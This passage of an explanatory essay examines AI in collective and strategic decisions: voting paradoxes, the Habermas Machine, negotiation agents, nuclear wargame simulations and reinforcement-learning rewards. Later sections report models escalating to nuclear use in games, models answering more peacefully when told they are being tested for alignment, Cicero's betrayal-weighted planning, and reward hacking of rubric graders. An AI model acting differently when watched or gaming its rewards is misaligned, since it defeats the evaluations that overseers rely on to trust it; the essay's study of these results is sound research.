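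They also argue that there is often no correct answer for a machine to find. Even when it is a fact that someone committed a crime, there may be no correct length for the sentence. This also undermines some of the claims made for AI. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) reports that every model it tested chose sentences that were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were, and suggests that properly prompted models can sentence more accurately than judges. As with social norms, closeness to the average doesn't show better judgement, so the result is better evidence of consistency than of judgement. Consistency is still valuable, because two people who did the same thing in the same circumstances can reasonably expect similar sentences.

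Solove and Matsumi argue that consistency is also dangerous because it makes bias worse. Suppose three of a city's ten judges refuse bail to almost everyone from one district. A defendant from there still has a 70% chance of getting a fairer judge, but would have no chance of a fairer decision if every court used one system with the same bias.

But it is easier to find and correct a bias in one system than in ten judges. The city could run a thousand real files through the system twice, changing only the address the second time, and count how many decisions changed. Judges would recognise the second copy of a file, and few would agree to take the test. This helps only if someone outside the company that built the system can run the test and make the company act on the result.

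## Combining the interests of people who disagree

A judge or planner who is torn between values only has to settle their own view, but a town has to combine the views of thousands of people. Even if every resident knows exactly what they want, the town as a whole may have no consistent preference.

Suppose 100 residents rank the three plans for the clinics.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
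|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Close the north clinic | Close the south clinic | Shorter hours at both |
| 35 | Close the south clinic | Shorter hours at both | Close the north clinic |
| 25 | Shorter hours at both | Close the north clinic | Close the south clinic |

Closing the north clinic beats closing the south clinic by 65 to 35. Closing the south clinic beats shorter hours by 75 to 25, but shorter hours beat closing the north clinic by 60 to 40. Whichever plan the council adopts, a majority would prefer a different one. The French mathematician Condorcet described such voting cycles in 1785.

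Better information about the voters would not help, because the table already contains their complete rankings. The winner depends on how the town counts them:

- If the plan with the most first choices wins, the town closes the north clinic.
- If each voter gives two points to their first choice and one to their second, closing the south clinic wins with 110 points, against 105 for closing the north clinic and 85 for shorter hours.
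- If the town first votes between the two closures and then between the winner and shorter hours, it shortens the hours.

In a knock-out like the last one, whichever plan enters last wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes can pick the result. Software that "combines residents' preferences" also has to use some method, and with these voters the method determines which plan wins.

### Arrow's theorem

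In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that no method of combining rankings is free of such problems. He considered methods that take any possible set of individual rankings of three or more options and produce a consistent ranking for the group. He asked for three more things:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two, and not on what they think of a third.
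- No single person's ranking always becomes the group's ranking.

Arrow proved that no method can meet all these conditions. The points system, for example, breaks the condition about third options. Suppose ten of the 35 voters whose first choice is closing the south clinic move shorter hours from second place to last. They still prefer closing the south clinic to closing the north one, and nobody else changes their ranking. But closing the north clinic now wins with 115 points, while closing the south clinic still has 110.

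Arrow's theorem applies to any program that turns individual rankings into a consistent group ranking, whether someone wrote its rules or it learned them from data. More computing power can't remove this limit, because the difficulty isn't in the calculation. The theorem also applies to human councils, so it gives people no advantage over machines.

One way around Arrow's theorem is to use the strength of people's preferences as well as their order. If the town knew how much each resident would lose under each plan, it could add up the losses. That requires a common scale for different people's losses, and residents would have a reason to exaggerate theirs. If an AI system had good records of travel and health, its estimates might be harder to distort than a survey's, but choosing the common scale would still be a value judgement.

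Majority cycles can also disappear if people's rankings become more alike in structure. Suppose the 40 voters who most want to close the north clinic come to rank shorter hours second, as a compromise between the closures. Shorter hours would then beat closing the south clinic by 65 to 35 and still beat closing the north clinic by 60 to 40, so the cycle would disappear without any voter changing their first choice. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority cycles can't occur if everyone places the options along the same line and prefers those nearer their favourite. In 2013 Christian List and colleagues found that discussion in organised citizens' forums moved people's rankings closer to this pattern. A machine that helped people discuss their differences could therefore make a collective choice easier even if it didn't produce a consensus.

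### What would the machine optimise?

Some political scientists object that democratic politics has no agreed standard of a good decision, so an AI system has no objective to optimise. A program can learn from past games of checkers because everyone agrees on the results, but there is no such agreement about whether past clinic closures were good decisions.

Even when nearly everyone shares a goal, such as less crime, voters may judge the same result differently depending on which party they support, and may change their minds years later. On this view, societies use debates and elections to work out what their goals should be, not just to find the right answer slowly. Debates and elections also keep societies free to change those goals, as many have done with the roles of men and women. Algorithms would then be useful mainly for choosing how to reach a stable goal that politicians have set,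 and only where similar cases come up often enough to learn from. They could, for example, predict which neighbourhoods will need more help for the elderly.

This is a good argument against letting a machine govern by a fixed formula for the public good. It doesn't show that councils choose better, because they have no agreed standard either. It also doesn't rule out a machine that helps people find a goal they can accept. Such a machine would need to write proposals and predict who would support them, but it wouldn't need to work out which policy is best. It could learn both skills from people's reactions to earlier proposals.

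### How the Habermas Machine works

Google DeepMind built a system of this sort and named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The participants never talk to one another. The system acts like a mediator who sees each party privately and then makes a proposal to all of them:

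1. Each member of a group, usually of five, spends five minutes writing an opinion. The average length is 65 words.
2. A language model reads the opinions and writes a number of candidate statements for the whole group, for example 32.
3. Another model, the *reward model*, predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes in an election, and shows the group the leading candidates.
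5. The participants rank these themselves, then write private criticisms of the winner.
6. The system writes revised statements that take account of the criticisms, and the participants vote again. Finally, they choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The simulated election in steps 3 and 4 contributed most to the quality of the statements, according to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, a later essay about the system. The developers needed a voting method in which nearly identical statements don't split the vote, and the essay gives the *Schulze method* as an example. When three options form a cycle, this method disregards the smallest majority. In the clinic vote, the smallest majority is the 60 to 40 vote for shorter hours over closing the north clinic, so the Schulze method would choose closing the north clinic. If the council withdrew the plan to close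 the south clinic, it would choose shorter hours instead. Arrow's theorem therefore still applies to the machine, because the machine's ranking of two options can depend on a third.

Its designers could instead have used predicted ratings. Suppose five people would rate one statement 7, 7, 7, 7 and 1 out of 7, and another 5, 5, 5, 5 and 4. The first has the higher total, 29 against 24, but the second is better for the least satisfied person. Rules tested in an earlier version of the system ranged from counting everyone's rating equally to considering only the person who disagreed most. The ratings don't determine which rule is fairer.

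### How well it did

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six, each with one member acting as mediator. The mediators had some training and could earn a generous bonus each time the group preferred their statement. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

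This is a modest advantage over beginners, and no professional mediators took part. A separate panel of 155 people rated the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. Its ratings did not differ significantly on how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

After the criticism stage, people preferred the revised statement to the original between 64% and 68% of the time. They might have done so only because they had put more work into the revised one, so the researchers ran another experiment in which some of the revised statements came from a version of the machine that hadn't seen the criticisms. People preferred the statements that took the criticisms into account.

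The process also reduced division. A group's agreement score was the larger side's share minus the smaller side's, so a group split four to one would score 80 − 20 = 60. The score rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions showed no such change.

But the machine may not be the reason views converged. They converged by a similar amount when groups preferred a human mediator's statement to the machine's. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the cause may be private mediation itself, whoever does it. If so, the machine mainly adds speed and low cost, since it wrote its statements in seconds and the human mediators took minutes.

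Minorities had more influence on the statements than critics of majority rule might expect. On average, the minority made up 29% of a group. The researchers measured where each text stood between the two sides, and found that the first statements gave minority opinions a proportional weight of 0.29. The statements revised after the criticisms gave them a weight of 0.36. Participants' own views nevertheless moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

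The researchers also held an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. After they deliberated, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change. Unlike most citizens' assemblies, this one had no expert testimony, and the machine doesn't check facts. If five residents wrongly believe that a bus connects the two clinics, the machine may rely on that bus in a statement they all like.

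### Agreeing on a statement and choosing a plan

All 100 voters in the clinic example might endorse the statement that "the town should keep care within reach of people who cannot travel, and share the burden of savings fairly". But their rankings of the three plans would stay the same, so the council would still face the cycle. Tessler and colleagues point out that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly, without agreeing with all of it. Such a description could be very useful to a council, but the council would still have to choose a plan. The experiments measured agreement with one position at a time, so they don't show whether the machine makes cycles among several plans less likely.

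Some philosophers object to the machine's aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation. According to Volpe, Habermas didn't think people should deliberate in order to reach consensus. People who argue well may end up understanding exactly why they disagree, but this would be a failure for a system trained to produce widely endorsed statements. The developers could train it differently, and *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that someone could prompt it to highlight disagreement instead.

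In a letter to *Science*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg also worried that people may trust the machine because they overestimate its objectivity, not realising that its designers chose how to rank the statements and tune the models (summarised in MINT Research's *Letter in Science*, 2025). Researchers could test this by telling some groups which statements would have won under other voting methods. If these groups endorsed the winner much less than the others, some of the original support came from a misunderstanding.

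The predictions could also cause unfairness. The reward model may wrongly predict the preferences of people who express themselves unusually or write in non-standard English, and the simulated election would then count votes they wouldn't have cast. Participants vote on the leading statements themselves, but they can't vote for one that the predictions have already eliminated. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* suggests letting participants see and correct the predictions about themselves.

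The essay also proposes a way to involve many more people. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among groups of ten tables, and finally among the ten groups. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage, which is easier than checking one summary of a thousand opinions. But repeated summarising can distort the result. If every stage followed its majority, a view could win with six supporters at each of six tables in each of six groups, which is 216 people out of 1,000. The Habermas Machine gives minorities more weight than majority rule does, but this may not prevent the problem on a large scale.

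### Later experiments

Most of the later experiments tested other ways of using AI in a discussion, with mixed results. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, by Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), is the most sobering. In this study, 879 people discussed, in groups of three, how to divide donations between charities. The groups chatted for five minutes per round, in most cases with a language model as facilitator. The donations totaled $7,200 of real money, and groups that agreed more had more influence on where it went.

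The facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement, but they changed some decisions, moving certain charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, mainly because they found it more inclusive, although participation was no more equal. They also reported more trust in the process under the same conditions in which the facilitator influenced the outcome.

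If discussion software moved 5.5% of a council's £10 million budget from one service to another, it would move £550,000, and councillors might still leave the meeting pleased with how fair it had been. Satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that a facilitator is neutral. The study had no human facilitators, who might also have steered the groups, and five minutes is very short. Its findings don't contradict the Habermas Machine results, which came from a slower, written process and a model trained for the task.

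AI did better at getting people to share what they knew. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), each member of a group had different information. Groups with an AI facilitator mentioned 2.9 more facts on average than groups without one, and about 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator. This could matter a lot to a council, because the receptionist who knows why patients come to the south clinic may otherwise say nothing.

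AI can also help people prepare for group discussions. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel, 2026) assigned 1,173 Americans in 391 small groups to prepare with a chatbot, reflect alone or do neither. The chatbot helped people structure their thoughts without telling them what to think. Groups that used it had better discussions, as measured by an index that includes how well people justify their arguments and how much they respect counterarguments. The improvement was fairly small, at about 0.3 standard deviations, and was largest in groups that disagreed.

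A vote leaves some people on the losing side, and a democracy depends on their accepting the result. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can make losing easier to accept. An AI interviewer asked people about their lives and their views on subjects such as the minimum wage. A display then let participants see where others stood on a proposal and listen to recordings about the experiences behind their views. All 181 participants saw decisions go against their preferences. Those who used the display considered the decisions more legitimate and trusted the process more, but they weren't consistently more willing to engage with people who disagreed with them. This use of AI doesn't need a consensus, so it is better suited to the clinic decision, in which either some users will lose their clinic or everyone will get shorter hours.

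### Uses outside the laboratory

The hardest setting so far has been a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, describe how more than 100 people wrote statements and voted on one another's. Nobody could vote on everything, so an algorithm predicted the missing votes. One of the two measures they used to pick out common ground scored each statement by

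the lowest share of agreement in any group.

Each statement's score is its level of support on the side that supports it less. A statement with 95% support on one side and 60% on the other scores 60, while one with 84% and 85% scores 84. A side therefore can't win by sending more people. A language model combined the best statements into clearer ones, human experts reviewed them, and the participants voted again. The final statements, which included joint demands to world leaders, had the support of at least 84% on each side.

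That is impressive given the circumstances, but the participants had already chosen to work for peace, so the result is weak evidence about the two populations. Konya and colleagues describe the project as a case study, not research, and they had little opportunity to test whether another method would have done as well.

The closest real case to the clinic example is a London consultation on care for adults who need support. According to Camden Council's *Who Cares?* (2026), it ran from September 2025 to March 2026 and involved more than 1,500 residents. In the first phase, over 1,200 people submitted priorities online and voted on other people's. The platform could predict how residents would vote on statements they hadn't seen, but the council didn't use these predictions because the provider hadn't resolved its technical questions.

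A smaller panel then met online. It tried a discussion platform meant to reduce the need for facilitators, but the council found it unsuitable. With 71 ideas to cover, discussions lasted only ten minutes, and many participants never discussed some of the ideas they were ranking. Hardly anyone used an AI tool that answered questions about care policy. For the last phase, the remaining 30 members went back to ordinary video calls with human facilitators and expert speakers. They agreed on what to expect from the council, the government and others, with 83% to 97% support.

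So people reached this agreement largely without the AI tools. The aims they agreed on were also fairly general, such as fair pay for care workers and sustainable funding. Few people oppose those aims, and the difficult part is deciding what to cut to pay for them. Still, all 30 members felt the process had taken their views into account, which the council could hardly have achieved with a score from a computer.

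AI has been more useful for reading large numbers of comments. In *How AI Can Unlock Public Wisdom and Revitalize Democratic Governance*, Sarabi (2025) reports that Fort Collins, Colorado, used it to analyse over 4,000 long responses about a disputed piece of land. The analysis informed the city council and a citizens' assembly, which agreed on 22 recommendations. Sarabi helps to design such programmes, so he isn't neutral, but he warns about "participation-washing", in which a government collects impressive amounts of public input and then ignores it.

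People may also choose not to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites a study of 1,850 Germans, which found that people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. If sceptics don't take part, even a perfectly fair AI will combine the views of an unrepresentative group.

### Taxes and shares designed by AI

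Researchers have also let AI design the rules for dividing money. In *The AI Economist* (2022), Stephan Zheng and colleagues at the software company Salesforce built a simulated economy in which artificial workers of varying skill gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses to earn coins. The workers learn by trial and error how to benefit themselves, while an AI planner learns what tax rates to set. Tax revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares.

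The researchers gave the planner the objective

equality × productivity,

where productivity is the total income and equality runs from 0, when one worker has everything, to 1, when all have the same. An economy with a total income of 1,000 and an equality of 0.5 scores 500. One with an income of 800 and an equality of 0.7 scores 560, so the planner would give up a fifth of all income to get there. Someone who cared more about growth could reject that exchange without making any mistake about economics.

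On this measure, the planner's taxes did about 16% better than those from a leading economic formula, even though the workers had learned to avoid tax by alternating between high and low incomes. The planner was therefore good at achieving a goal that the researchers had chosen. Unlike real taxpayers, the simulated workers couldn't vote or resent an unfair tax.

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Raphael Koster and colleagues at DeepMind used people's votes to guide the design of a rule for dividing money. Four players received unequal amounts and chose how much to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and the rule then divided it among them. In the invented round shown in the table, the players together contribute 11 coins, which grow to 17.6. The table shows what they would get back under three rules that people might propose.

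| Player | Started with | Contributed | Equal shares | In proportion to the amount contributed | In proportion to the fraction contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 4.4 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4.4 | 6.4 | 8.8 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| D | 4 | 0 | 4.4 | 0 | 0 |

Equal shares would give D as much as everyone else, even though D contributed nothing. Dividing by the amount each person contributed favours A, who had more to give. Dividing by the fraction of what they had that each person contributed favours B, who gave everything.

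The researchers trained simulated players to behave and vote like real ones, then trained an AI to find the rule that would win the most votes. The AI's rule was closest to paying players according to the fraction of their money they put in, but it returned almost nothing to those who put in less than about half. A majority of new human players preferred this rule to the ones people had proposed.

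Here the players' votes determined which rule was best, but the researchers had chosen winning votes as the aim. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the well-known danger that a majority can vote to exploit a minority. With one rich player and three poor ones, a rule that took everything from the rich player might win three votes to one.

In a later study, published in 2025, Koster and colleagues used a game in which players receive resources from a shared pool and decide how much to give back. This time they trained the AI to maximise the players' total return. It learned to be more generous when the pool was full and to give less for a while to players who gave little back. Returns were larger and more equal than under the other rules. The researchers then studied what the AI did and wrote a similar rule that people could understand, which the players liked better. A town could use AI in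 the same way, to discover a good rule that residents can read, debate and amend.

Popularity is also an unstable objective when preferences form a cycle. Suppose a system keeps replacing the town's current plan with one that would beat it in a majority vote. It would replace closing the north clinic with shorter hours, shorter hours with closing the south clinic, and closing the south clinic with closing the north one. At least 60 of the 100 voters would support each change, and the system would never finish. The town could stop it by allowing only one change, but the final plan would then depend on the plan the town started with.

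## Bargaining and crises, where others respond

A council also has to deal with people who react to what it does. A union may ask for more because the council gave way last time, whereas building a low flood barrier doesn't make a river rise.

Suppose closing the south clinic would save £300,000, and the staff threaten a strike that would cost the town £900,000. If only money counts, the council should go ahead when

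*p* × 900,000 < 300,000,

that is, when the probability *p* of a strike is below one third. But *p* depends partly on what the staff expect the council to do. If they have backed down twice before, the council may put *p* at 20% and close the clinic. Staff who foresee this have a reason to strike over something minor first, so that the council will believe their next threat. They could also announce the strike publicly, which would make it embarrassing to back down. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that the credibility of a threat depends partly on showing resolve and limiting one's own future options.

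Promises have the same problem. The staff's offer to forgo a pay rise if both clinics stay open will do little to persuade the council if it expects them to ask for double next year.

### Cicero

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players command the European powers of the early twentieth century. They negotiate in private, then reveal their moves all at once. Players need allies to win, but nothing forces them to keep a promise.

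Meta's Cicero (2022) played it by combining a planner with a language model:

1. A model trained on human games predicts each player's moves from the board and the conversation.
2. The planner looks for moves that do well against those predictions.
3. The language model writes messages that fit the planned moves.
4. Filters remove nonsensical or damaging messages, and the system plans again as replies arrive.

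The planner also had to stay close to human habits. A program that learns only by playing copies of itself can become excellent at chess, but in Diplomacy it may expect its allies to follow conventions that no person knows. Cicero's planner therefore gave each move *a* a probability proportional to

*τ*(*a*) × e^(*Q*(*a*)/*λ*),

where *τ*(*a*) is the probability that a person would choose it, *Q*(*a*) is its expected value, and *λ* sets how closely to follow people. Suppose people would betray an ally 20% of the time, and betrayal is worth one point more than loyalty. With *λ* = 1 the planner would betray the ally about 40% of the time, and with *λ* = 0.25 about 93%.

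In 2022 Cicero played 40 games anonymously in an online league. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. According to *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), its language model had 2.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

Cicero's success came mainly from its planner. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran two dozen further games between Cicero and people. Cicero consistently outplayed them but struggled with deception and persuasion. Its record is therefore better evidence of skill at choosing moves than at winning people over, and winning people over is most of what a council does in a pay dispute.

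### Negotiating over money

Newer language models can beat people at haggling. In *PieArena* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 negotiated a single price with trained business students. In a balanced set of 68 results, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the money at stake and the students took 39.7%.

When two sides negotiate only over price, one side's gain is the other's loss. The council's talks with its staff also cover hours, jobs and the clinics, so both sides can gain by giving up what they value less. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of bargaining with 216 people in groups of three. The players traded coloured chips without knowing what the chips were worth to one another. If a blue chip is worth $0.20 to one player and $0.90 to another, both gain when the first sells it to the second for $0.50.

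In the version with three colours, people achieved 59% of the greatest possible gain and language models from 2024 achieved up to 62%. The models made cautious offers that other models usually accepted, while people made offers that looked fairer but were refused more often. A program built for the game did best, with 74% to 80% across the versions. It tracked the probability of each combination of values the other players might have and ruled out those that their choices contradicted. But people played only with people and models only with models, so the scores don't show which would do better if they played each other.

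Qian and colleagues also point to a mathematical limit. When people's valuations are private, no system of bargaining can guarantee both that they achieve every possible gain and that they have no reason to misrepresent what they want. Like Arrow's theorem, this limit applies to people and machines alike.

Understanding the other side doesn't always lead to a better deal. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, told language models what the other side wanted. The models took this into account accurately and early in their reasoning, but their results didn't reliably improve and depended heavily on the opening offers.

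More capable models don't necessarily drive harder bargains. In the simulated supply deals of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), sellers gained $2,823 when GPT-5.2 negotiated and $1,699 when the much weaker GPT-4o mini did. As a buyer, GPT-4o mini reached agreement less reliably but kept more of the gain when it did. GPT-5.2's more even split is a drawback for a town that wants the cheapest contract, but not necessarily for one that wants its supplier to renew.

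A stronger model had an advantage in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a market in which AI agents traded the belongings of 69 of the company's employees. In the round that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Anthropic also ran test rounds in which some people had a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. Yet people rated the two models' deals as about equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 was the fairest score.

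Companies such as Walmart and Maersk already use AI to negotiate with suppliers, according to MIT Sloan (2026). A town that negotiates with a cheap AI system could lose money to a supplier with a better one without noticing.

Friendliness seems to help AI negotiators. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a competition in which people wrote instructions for them. Warmth was an important factor in success, while dominance helped negotiators claim a larger share when they reached a deal. In an article about the competition, Walsh reports that aggressive negotiators were more likely to reach a deadlock. In Project Deal, however, telling an agent to be aggressive had no significant effect on its prices or its chance of a sale.

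An AI negotiator's results also depend on how people treat it. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people bargain in groups of three over 12 points, which any two players could divide between themselves. All the players were human, but some were labelled as AI. In groups with both labels, the players labelled as AI earned about 18% less. Others left them out of deals somewhat more often, but most of the gap came from worse terms in the deals that included them. The penalty was about the same when the label described an AI acting for a person. A council that sent an AI to negotiate might therefore do worse than one that sent an equally skilled person.

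### Escalation in simulated crises

Mistakes about how others will react are most dangerous between armed states. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. The models chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, with ten runs of each.

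All five models escalated at first, even when the scenario began without a conflict. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in 0.13% to 0.21% of their actions, depending on the scenario, and a version of GPT-4 trained only to continue text used them in about 7%. Never using them is still weak evidence of safety, because a model that used nuclear weapons in one run out of ten would have about a 4% chance of not using them in 30 runs.

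The researchers scored each action as 2^*x* − 4, where *x* runs from 1 for de-escalation to 6 for a nuclear attack. A peaceful action scores −2 and a nuclear attack 60, so thirty peaceful actions cancel out one nuclear attack. The average score is useful for comparing models, but not for deciding whether a model is safe.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national-security experts, who worked in 48 teams on a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The models simulated teams in the same crisis, with 80 games for each set-up. GPT-3.5 matched how often the experts chose 16 of the 21 possible actions, while GPT-4 matched 10 and GPT-4o matched 9. The simulated team members rarely disagreed, and describing them all as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change their choices.

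Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested newer models in a longer contest between two nuclear powers. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21.

| Model | Games won, no deadline | Games won, deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached the level of strategic nuclear threats |
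|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 33% | 86% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 75% | 64% | 36% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25% | 38% | 79% | 29% |

In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two resulted from a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a model's choice with a more extreme one.

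The models managed their reputations with some skill. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low stakes, but it usually went further than announced when the stakes were higher. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline, and its opponents took advantage. With a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game, sometimes after its opponents had come to expect restraint. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne can't be sure that time pressure caused the change.

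### Why the results differ

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a similar border crisis and got a very different result. Their AI players avoided war in the first two versions, even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when the designers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suggest that a game's goals cause escalation more than the models' dispositions do. Others blame training text that contains much more about threats and deterrence than about backing down. League and Dawson can't tell which explanation is right, because they ran each version only a few times and let players write their own moves instead of choosing from a list.

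The rate of nuclear use also depends on whether researchers count single decisions or whole games. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to choose one of five options in each of 76 escalation scenarios. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of the answers were a nuclear threat or nuclear use, and no model chose nuclear use more than 1.9% of the time. Payne's games had about 31 choices each. If each choice carried an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, about 45% of games would include it. The length of the games could therefore explain much of the difference from Payne's 95%, but not all of it.

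### What a game can show when nothing is at stake

Models may behave differently in these simulations than in a real crisis because no one dies in them. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, how willing they were to start a war, from 0 to 100. He varied five facts about the war, such as its chance of success and the number of civilian victims, and collected 12,800 answers. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" reduced the average from 20.7 to 7.3. The chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models before the sentence was added, but civilian victims had the largest effect for 12 models afterward.

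A government therefore can't assume that a model that is peaceful in a test will be peaceful in use. Nor can it assume that a model that launches missiles in a game would launch them in a real crisis, since the model may be treating the game as a game. Human players can also behave differently in games, and League and Dawson note that wargames push them towards action. But people know what a real war would mean for their families, and Payne suggests that this kind of fear may have helped keep leaders from using nuclear weapons.

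There is also little human behaviour to compare the models with. Payne's study included no human players, and the experts in the Taiwan crisis never played against the models. No state has used nuclear weapons in a crisis between great powers, but that could be because leaders are careful or because they have been lucky.

Lamparth and colleagues designed their crisis to have no best action, so a model that differed from the experts was not necessarily worse. Their sample of experts also leaned towards an American point of view.

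Simulations can still reveal some faults even when nobody knows the right answer. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and on average a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation prompts. Unpredictability can be useful against an opponent, but an adviser that recommends a threat one day and restraint the next, without warning that the choice was close, confuses its own side. Matlin (2026) reasonably argues in *Position* that wargames can expose failures but can't show that a system is safe enough to inform real policy.

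### Winning and governing

By Payne's scoring, Claude was the best player, with eight wins and four losses against the other models. It won by repeatedly threatening strategic nuclear war. In one scenario, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear warnings, although one slowly lost territory. That side lost under the rules, but many of its citizens would surely have preferred this defeat to most of Claude's victories.

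The rules of a game define winning in advance, but members of a government often disagree about what counts as success while they are negotiating. If the staff agree to a pay freeze and both clinics stay open, one councillor may call it a success because it saves money, and another may call it a failure because nurses will leave for better-paid jobs. The staff may be just as divided. A negotiator who gets 60% of the money has not resolved these disagreements and may have made the next negotiation harder.

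A better test would have people and AI systems negotiate for several months with the same staff representatives over pay, hours and the clinics. Researchers could then check whether the agreement lasted, how many nurses left, and whether each side would deal with the same negotiator again.

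## How judgement is trained when no answer can be checked

Much of the recent progress in AI comes from *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts a task many times, a grader gives each attempt a reward, and training makes attempts like the best ones more likely. What AI systems learn therefore depends partly on how easily an attempt can be checked. A computer can often check a mathematical proof in minutes, while a pay agreement can take years to succeed or fail.

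Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a maths problem and two of them reach the right answer. If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the average reward is 0.25. One common method subtracts this average from each solution's reward, so the right ones count as +0.75 and the wrong ones as −0.25. A program can check the answers to millions of problems, and nobody has to show the model how to solve them.

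Programming and maths have gained most from this. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in those two fields, but warns that tasks whose answers are harder to check may not have seen the same speed-up. METR, which tests AI models, measures tasks by how long they would take a skilled person. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models succeed half the time on checkable tasks of about 27 hours, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

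### Three rewards for a clinic recommendation

A developer training a system to advise on clinic closures would need some way to reward it. One option is a program that checks whether a plan saves the required sum and whether its figures add up. But closing the north clinic, closing the south clinic and shortening the hours at both might all pass. All three plans would then earn the same reward, so the system would not learn which to prefer.

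Another option is to train on human approval, by having people read two recommendations and pick the better one. People can't read millions of recommendations, so developers usually train a second model to predict their choices, much like the reward model in the Habermas Machine. What the system learns depends on who the raters are. If most of them use the north clinic, the system will probably learn to recommend closing the south one.

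The developer could also write down what a good recommendation should contain and have another model check for it. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe how this works. Each question comes with its own list of criteria, called a *rubric*, and each criterion has a weight. When all the criteria describe desirable features, the reward is

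(total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all the criteria).

Suppose recommendation A gives each item on the list one vague sentence. Recommendation B explains in detail which patients could not reach the other clinic and what would happen to them, but leaves out the staff.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the amount saved | 3 | Met | Met |
| Discusses elderly users | 3 | Met | Met |
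| Discusses transport | 2 | Met | Met |
| Discusses effects on staff | 2 | Met | Not met |
| Reward | | 1.0 | 0.8 |

A council would learn more from B, but training would push the system towards A. The developer could add a criterion such as "gives the right weight to the danger to the elderly", but the grading model could apply it only if it already had the judgement the training was supposed to produce.

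### When approval rewards flattery

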